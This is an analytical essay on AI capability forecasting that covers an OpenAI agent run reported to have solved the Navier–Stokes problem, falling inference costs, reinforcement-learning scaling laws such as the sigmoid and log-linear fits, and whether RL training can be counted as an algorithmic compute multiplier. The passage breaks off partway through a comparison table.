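On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can develop speeds that grow without limit in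 a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. The company launched groups of agents on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. Staff also collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a version that the proof checker Lean could verify.

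The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would put Navier–Stokes' share at $6.5 million.

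For several million dollars, an existing system produced a result that mathematicians had sought for decades. The spending was useful because Lean could check which proofs were correct, however many attempts failed. But the formula for independent tries doesn't apply to this run, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and people redirected them as they worked.

The run is much less informative about the underlying model. OpenAI reported no attempt with 100 agents, or with an older model and the same budget, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the spending from the effect of training. Training clearly contributed, since the model was new and, by OpenAI's account, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched to a further trained version during the run. One success also doesn't show how often the same effort would succeed, especially since OpenAI had tried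 several problems and concentrated on the most promising.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the work also relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced breakdowns of this kind with forces that were not smooth. OpenAI began after hearing rumors about work that turned out to be by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI, including OpenAI's models, on related problems. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

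### From affordable once to routine

A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but has to pay for inference on every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

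Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold and attributes it to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Ruiloba Portilla's median for a broad index of benchmarks is 73-fold, but an alternative calculation gives 27-fold.

Much of this fall requires new training, since o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna are different models. The 13-fold rate is therefore too high for an unchanged model. Such a model still gets cheaper as chips improve, engineers find more efficient ways to run it and competition lowers prices.

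Cheaper inference can let the same model solve more problems on a fixed budget. Suppose a company will pay $10 to solve a problem, and its model has a 5 percent chance of solving it on each independent try. At $1 a try, the company can afford ten tries and has a 40.1 percent chance of success. At 10 cents a try, it can afford a hundred and has a 99.4 percent chance, as long as it can check the answers cheaply.

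The same arithmetic applies to feats that only a large lab can afford at first. If a $5 million run became three times cheaper each year on the same model, it would cost about $560,000 after two years. At the 13-fold rate, which includes gains from new models, it would cost about $30,000. A university department could then pay for a search that once required the resources of OpenAI.

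## How performance scales with reinforcement learning compute

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so each new problem needs the extra tries again. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of sampling to train the model on problems whose answers a program can check. After training, the model may solve in one try a problem that used to take twenty. RLVR doesn't require a new pretraining run, but it can use a great deal of compute, and several research groups have measured how much that compute improves performance.

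### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of these groups use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method to train a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With an automatic checker, one round goes like this:

1. The training software picks a batch of problems.
2. The current model writes a group of separate attempts at each problem, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
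3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.
4. For each attempt, the software subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
5. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. It also limits how far one batch can change the model.
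6. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If six of the eight were correct, each correct attempt would have an advantage of about 0.6, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. The method is crude in that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any mistakes in the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

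An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate each attempt's likely score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. But it often uses far more attempts per problem, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and its model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

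If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating it took as much compute as any other. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 66 percent of the time, but will fail all 64 attempts only 4 percent of the time. Problems the model nearly always solves are just as uninformative. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model, and they need harder ones as it improves.

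Each problem also needs a reliable way to check the result, such as a known answer or a set of tests, and an agent needs a computer or other environment to act in. Developers can reuse problems to some extent. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of mathematics problems more often. Repeating the problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted.

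### Why generating attempts takes most of the time

A model writes an attempt one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to load the model's parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of this loading as the main limit on generation. Updating the model on a finished attempt is faster because the chip can process all the tokens together. The software also has to keep generating new attempts because old ones came from an earlier version of the model.

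*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating answers took from 70 percent to over 90 percent of the time for each training step. In the paper's own tests, which had shorter answers, it took 49 to 58 percent. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81 percent for one model and 87 percent for another. The second model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and accounted for most of the time. Checking answers can take far less time. In an earlier stage of the same project, it took about 11 seconds over 150 training steps. Agent tasks can be slower to check, because the software may have to wait for tools or run long tests.

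These are shares of time. Generation's share of the arithmetic is smaller because chips spend much of the time waiting for memory. Reinforcement learning studies often measure compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), while T, the training compute in a two-stage model, is in FLOP. More efficient inference can speed up generation, which reduces the GPU-hours per training step but not the FLOP. If generation takes 80 percent of each step's time and becomes twice as fast, a GPU-hour yields 1.67 times as much training.

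### The sigmoid law

The most extensive public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which is also about 100,000 GPU-hours, though on older chips. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this was 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute.

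Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. They fitted the average score with a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

R(C) = R0 + (ceiling − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is reinforcement learning compute, not capability, and R(C) is the score after that much compute. R0 is the score before reinforcement learning, and the ceiling is the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R0 to the ceiling, and B determines how steep the curve is.

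Suppose R0 is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 GPU-hours the score is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. At 30,000 it is 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 1/3) = 0.50, and at 90,000 it is 0.56. The first tripling of compute adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6. Another tripling, to 270,000, would add less than 3.

To test the curve's predictions, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out an erratic early period. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65 as the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which was far too high. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave ceilings that differed by at most 0.015, so the team treats differences under 0.02 as noise.

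Extrapolating from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests, because most of the improvement had already happened. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93 percent of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 percent by 100,000. In the standard 16,000-hour runs and a run with a larger model, about 90 percent of the gain was complete where the extrapolation began. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers can recognize when a run is levelling off and estimate where it will end up, but much weaker evidence that they could predict the ceiling from the first tenth of a run.

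### Multipliers on reinforcement learning compute

The formula shows which improvements are equivalent to a fixed increase in compute. The table starts from the worked example and changes one number at a time. Each entry shows how many times as much reinforcement learning compute the original method would need to match the improved one.

| Change | At 10,000 GPU-hours | At 30,000 | At 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
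| Halve Cmid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Double B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Raise the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.67 | 5 | No finite value |

Halving Cmid gives an exact twofold compute multiplier. The formula depends on compute only through the ratio Cmid/C, so the improved method reaches the same score with half the compute. It reaches 0.40 at 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 at 15,000 and 0.56 at 45,000, scores that took the original method 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 GPU-hours.

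With B raised from 1 to 2, the improved method scores 0.56 at 30,000 GPU-hours, and the original needs 90,000 to match it. In general, the multiplier for a change from B to B′ is

k(C) = (C/Cmid)^(B′/B − 1)

When B doubles, this is simply C/Cmid. At 5,000 GPU-hours it equals 0.5, so the steeper method is worse there.

With a higher ceiling, the improved method scores 0.575 at 30,000 GPU-hours, while the original method needs 150,000 to match it. At 40,000 GPU-hours, the improved method reaches 0.60, the original's ceiling, and from that point on no finite multiplier exists. Of the three changes, only a lower Cmid gives the same multiplier at every scale, as the earlier test requires.

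Even that multiplier applies only to reinforcement learning compute. Converting it into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute requires further assumptions.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL. These are the values they fitted for four versions of it:

| Run | Ceiling | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
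| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Allowing attempts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the performance ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it. Increasing the batch from 768 attempts to 2,048 had almost the same effect. In both cases the standard run was ahead at first, but the modified run later overtook it. No single compute multiplier fits either change, because the multiplier would be below 1 early in the run and infinite by the end.

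Other choices also mattered before the recipe was complete. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function, which converts advantages into changes to the model, also made a large difference. But changing how the loss was averaged or the advantages were scaled mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A schedule that sent each update to the generating chips immediately, leaving them idle less often, also mainly affected speed.

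The division between choices that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed isn't fixed, however. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceilings of all the versions were within the 0.02 margin. Even the more precise arithmetic now made little difference to the smaller model, though it still helped the larger one. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole combination of model, problems and training method, so measuring a change in one recipe doesn't establish its effect in another.

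Some runs also failed before they reached a ceiling. With GRPO settings modelled on DeepSeek's, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. This typically happened when 10 to 15 percent of attempts hit the length limit, and performance did not recover without intervention. The sigmoid can only rise, so it can't describe a run whose performance falls. Stable training may matter more than any gain in speed, since it lets a lab use compute that would otherwise be wasted.

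The number of attempts per problem is harder to classify. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of attempts. They write the total as

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × training steps

As total compute grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. With 32 problems per batch, a model given few attempts per problem learned quickly but stopped improving early, while one given more attempts kept improving for longer. On easy problems, more attempts mostly made success more reliable, while on hard ones they helped the model find rare correct solutions to learn from.

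Khatri and colleagues found little difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they held the batch size constant, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems in each batch. Cheng, Xie and colleagues instead kept the number of problems constant and let the batch grow, so one problem might get 512 attempts. The results are compatible if much of the benefit comes from larger batches.

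### The log-linear law

A simpler formula has no ceiling:

R(C) = Rref + b × log₁₀(C/Cref)

Rref is the score at a reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for the company's own model. The share of training problems the model solved on a single attempt rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, as did the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Its accuracy on new problems also rose smoothly. These results are useful evidence from a commercial model, but Meta chose which plots to publish and did not give the amount of compute.

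The two laws agree over short ranges. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the log-linear law as a straight-line approximation to the part of the sigmoid that has not yet levelled off. In the worked example, the tangent to the sigmoid at 10,000 GPU-hours rises by 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute. It predicts 0.51 at 30,000 GPU-hours, close to the sigmoid's 0.50, but 0.62 at 90,000, which is above the sigmoid's ceiling.

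In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics and once on mathematics and programming together. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Their test was harder than the one in the ScaleRL study because it included benchmarks unlike the training problems.

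Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well, and the paper reports an R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.99 "on average". This presumably refers to scores averaged over several benchmarks, because the fits to individual benchmarks range from about 0.85 to 0.99. Beyond step 200, predictions were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but less reliable for programming and planning. Neither law was better overall, as the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau, as the sigmoid predicts.

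The fitted ceilings were sometimes close to meaningless, because a run that hasn't begun to level off contains little information about its ceiling. For the mixed run's scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling was 0.485 when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they used training steps. For the mathematics run on the same benchmark, the ceiling was a perfect score and Cmid was more than a million GPU-hours.

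Cheng, Huang and colleagues also show mathematically why such different laws can both fit. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a language model picks each of several strategies for solving a problem. Both laws then closely approximate the change in the score over a small enough range. A good fit over a twofold or threefold increase in compute is therefore weak evidence about how the score will change over the next hundredfold increase.

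Longer extrapolation has worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately predicted the performance of training runs with up to 100 times as much compute in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Predictions were much better when the study measured performance with Elo ratings instead of average game scores. Neither environment involved a language model, so the result does not show that extrapolation over such a range works for language models.

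### Model size and pretraining

Larger models generally gain more from the same reinforcement learning compute. In the ScaleRL study, Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

Tan and colleagues compared model sizes more systematically, training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They found a power law in the error rate, the share of test problems the model gets wrong:

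log(error rate) = −k(N) × log(C) + constant

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Here k(N) is the learning efficiency of a model with N parameters, and Kmax is the limit k(N) approaches as models grow. A model with N0 parameters has half that maximum efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times as much compute would cut the error rate by about 21 percent, for example from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

Curves fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the same formula worked for Meta's Llama 3 models. Learning efficiency rose with size, but by less beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one with the same total compute, because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps. In Craftax, too, the best model size did not rise steadily with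 compute.

Under the power law, the error rate can fall towards zero, which implies a performance ceiling of 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues got the same implausible ceiling when they fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run. Perhaps the runs by Tan and colleagues covered only the part of the curve where a ceiling has little effect.

Their gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics benchmarks, but did little for programming or science questions and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, however, found that mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 29.4 to 35.3 percent, but lowered its score on a test of tool use from 30.9 to 22.7 percent. A scaling curve for mathematics therefore can't be used to predict performance on AI research.

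Shen and colleagues studied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, using chess to keep costs down. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then trained some with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on puzzles with one correct solution each. The main analysis covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

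Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well. The rank correlation was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning compute, the smallest amount considered, and 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP (ignoring the sign, since lower loss went with higher scores). Models pretrained on more data also improved faster, and data mattered more for this than the number of parameters. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

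In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. At small budgets, pretraining helped more because reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak model. The exact shares may not apply to large language models, but the experiments show that the gain from reinforcement learning compute depends on the pretraining before it. A curve fitted to one pretrained model can therefore underestimate what the same reinforcement learning would achieve with a better one.

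## Whether reinforcement learning can be counted as a compute multiplier

Forecasters can keep the simple formula C = C(A × T) if they count reinforcement learning as part of algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose a lab pretrains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, adds a little reinforcement learning and gets the performance of an ordinary 10²⁶ FLOP model. The reinforcement learning then counts as a tenfold increase in A. Forecasters don't need to know how much compute it used, which labs rarely publish.

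The accounting works if three claims hold:

- A model with enough extra pretraining, and no reinforcement learning, would reach the same scores.
- Reinforcement learning is worth about the same amount of pretraining on every task of interest.
- That exchange rate stays the same as models grow.

### The tenfold estimate

Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the multiplier in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They compared OpenAI's first reasoning models with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably built them on. They fitted a sigmoid relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate each reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o.

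The gain was about 9 for the reasoning model o1 on GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science. Gains on two sets of competition mathematics problems were also on the order of 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from, so almost all of the gain would count as a rise in A.

They also treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and estimated gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The pairing was a guess, but it fits figures from Kaplan's December 2026 post. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists a pretraining loss of about 0.279 for both models. GPT-4o and o1 also have matching losses, at about 0.904 on OpenAI's own test data.

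Roughly half of the Claude gain, on a logarithmic scale, appeared when Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without extended thinking. The other half came from extended thinking, which made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long. If the whole gain is a factor of 10, training alone contributed a factor of about 3 (√10 ≈ 3.2). Putting the full 10 into A would count extra inference compute as better training.

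Another problem would have the opposite effect, understating the gain from reasoning. The later GPT models on the fitted curve had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain, though they see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

### Could more pretraining have done the same?

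GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, is a rare example of improving pretraining without adding reasoning training. Its pretraining loss was 0.876, well below GPT-4o's. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten points more than GPT-4o. But o1 and o3 scored higher still, at 142.5 and 149, with pretraining hardly better than GPT-4o's.

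If further cuts in loss had kept adding points at the same rate, an ordinary model would have needed a loss of about 0.842 to match o3. OpenAI has since gone well below that, to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so enough pretraining could conceivably match o3's average score. But an extrapolation from two models is weak evidence, and OpenAI's recent models have also had reinforcement learning, so their scores don't show what pretraining alone would achieve.

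Ho and Berg add that when the estimated gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run may be impossible because there isn't enough text for it. Synthetic data could make up the shortfall but would probably change how performance scales. If reasoning models wrote that data, the comparison would also become circular, since the "pretraining only" model would be learning from the output of models trained with reinforcement learning.

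### Uneven gains across tasks

The evidence gives less support to the claim of a common exchange rate, because the gains from reasoning vary widely by task. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on one of the mathematics tests as on GPQA Diamond. Across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent and more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. It barely helped with creative writing or with GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photo was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing.

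Ho and Berg suspect that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer. They don't think this explains everything, since o1 and o3-mini also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. Benchmarks favor tasks with checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work. Epoch AI, analyzing the faster progress since reasoning models arrived, likewise warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

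AI research includes tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that trains a model faster, and tasks that it can't, such as deciding whether a research question is worth asking. A multiplier measured on mathematics could therefore be far too high for the feedback loop.

On some tasks the multiplier is below 1, because training makes the model worse at them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. The multiplier evidently depends on the starting model as well as the task.

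### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Yafah Edelman and colleagues explain this by the small amount of compute that post-training started from. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

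Epoch AI gives the example of a model developed with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. It estimates that with the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. Tripling post-training would add $4 million to the original budget, while tripling pretraining would add $400 million, and Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training would bring at least as large a benefit.

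OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and training data to do this well on such a large model, and that competition, especially from Anthropic in programming, put it under pressure to release something. GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop, even though its training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

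Reinforcement learning loses this advantage as it grows. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing faster than pretraining compute for much more than a year. It also expected total training compute to grow again with GPT-6, to well above GPT-5's level and probably above GPT-4.5's.

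Growth in reinforcement learning compute appears to have slowed, as predicted. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, a lab that used 10²³ FLOP in September 2024 would have used 10²⁹ two years later. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, growth must have fallen well below the earlier pace.

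It is less clear whether training runs have started growing again. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published GPT-6's training compute. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little after GPT-4, except in GPT-4.5, and then began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. A forum commenter, gw, thinks OpenAI fixed problems that had held back larger pretraining runs for two years and then used the chips it had accumulated (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Better algorithms and data could also produce such a fall in loss.

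Anthropic's experience fits less well with the prediction that runs will get larger. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

How far reinforcement learning can replace pretraining depends partly on whether it teaches the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) new ways to solve problems or only brings out abilities the model already has. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation. Pachocki's description of most techniques as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces is close to the elicitation view.

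The usual test gives the base model and the trained model many tries at the same problems and compares their coverage (the share solved at least once). The trained model nearly always does better with one try. If the base model catches up or overtakes it when both get a thousand tries, training seems to have made the base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, and many people took it as evidence for elicitation. Liu and colleagues found the same year that longer training could broaden coverage. The gains were generally largest on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded.

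Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in their October 2026 experiments, which compared models' coverage at 1,024 tries. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better with one try and worse with 1,024. But on a planning task called BoxNet, mathematics training raised Qwen's score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one try and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. On a set of programming problems, coverage changed in opposite directions depending on whether the training included only mathematics or programming problems as well.

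Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses each strategy can raise or lower coverage. Suppose 90 percent of a benchmark's problems need algebra and the rest need exhaustive search. The base model uses algebra on 40 percent of its tries and search on 2 percent, and its other tries fail. After training, it uses algebra on 90 percent of its tries and search on 0.001 percent. Its score with one try rises from 36 to 81 percent. But with 1,024 tries, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model solves only about 90 percent.

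Suppose the base model had used search on 0.01 percent of its tries and training raised this to 1 percent. With 1,024 tries, coverage of the search problems would rise from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, even though the model had learned no new strategy. Wider coverage after longer training is therefore compatible with elicitation. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, so it doesn't establish that elicitation is all that happens.

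The team also compared the strategies each Qwen model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search.

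Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. If a base model uses a strategy in 5 percent of its answers, there is a 44 percent chance that it won't appear in any of 16. The models were also fairly small and trained for 200 steps on mathematics, sometimes with a little programming. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and training on that scale could have quite different effects.

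I doubt that any number of samples could settle whether an ability was "in" the base model.

A language model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries the base model would solve nearly everything. The number of tries it needs matters more for estimating a compute multiplier. If the base model needs 20 tries and a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning mainly saves inference compute. Without a checker, the base model's 20 tries are of little use, and the gain from training is much larger.

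### Two budgets that interact

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model already does at least occasionally, so it depends on pretraining under either view. If a weak model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 625 GRPO groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and it will learn nothing from the rest. A stronger model with a 5 percent chance will succeed at least once in 56 percent of groups, so the same number of attempts gives it about 350 times as many groups to learn from.

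In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Shen and colleagues likewise found that chess models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning.

This undermines the claim that the exchange rate stays the same as models grow. Suppose ten times as much pretraining adds 5 points to any model's score, while a fixed amount of reinforcement learning adds 2 points to a small model and 6 to a large one. The reinforcement learning then has the same effect as multiplying pretraining by 10^(2/5), or about 2.5, for the small model and by 10^(6/5), or about 16, for the large one. A forecaster who measured the multiplier on the small model would badly underestimate it for frontier models.

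Larger models also make each attempt more expensive, one reason Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's choice of a smaller model for GPT-5. Pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute can partly replace each other, as o3's lead over GPT-4.5 shows. Kaplan expects that if labs agreed to limit pretraining, they would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models.

### Three ways to count it

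The simplest approach is to treat reinforcement learning as a one-time multiplier. When a lab adopts reasoning training, A rises by a factor of perhaps 3 to 10, and everything else in the model stays the same. This describes the results of the first reasoning models on mathematics and science reasonably well.

A one-time multiplier fits what followed less well, because it would raise the line of capability over time once without changing its slope. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.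 Other changes in the same period, including help from coding agents, could have contributed.

A second compute input would let reinforcement learning keep contributing as labs spend more on it:

C = C(A_P × P, A_R × R)

Here P is pretraining compute, R is reinforcement learning compute, and A_P and A_R are the efficiency of each. The gains from R can follow their own curve, such as the sigmoid or log-linear law, and can depend on P. Adding P and R would hide this. If R rises from 1 percent of P to 10 percent, total training compute rises by only 9 percent, though capability may rise a great deal.

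The third treatment adds a stock of tasks and environments, because more compute is of little use once a model has learned all it can from its tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 512 problems per step, enough to go through the collection of 48,000 mathematics problems about twice. If each problem stayed useful for 25 repetitions, as Tan and colleagues' results suggest it might, the collection would last for about 2,300 steps. A lab with a thousand times as much compute would need new problems long before it had used all that compute. The stock also becomes less useful as models improve and its problems get too easy.

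The treatments give different answers when a lab changes one thing at a time:

| Change | One-time multiplier | Second compute input | Stock of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute | The usual gain from pretraining | A gain that depends on R | A gain that also depends on having hard enough tasks |
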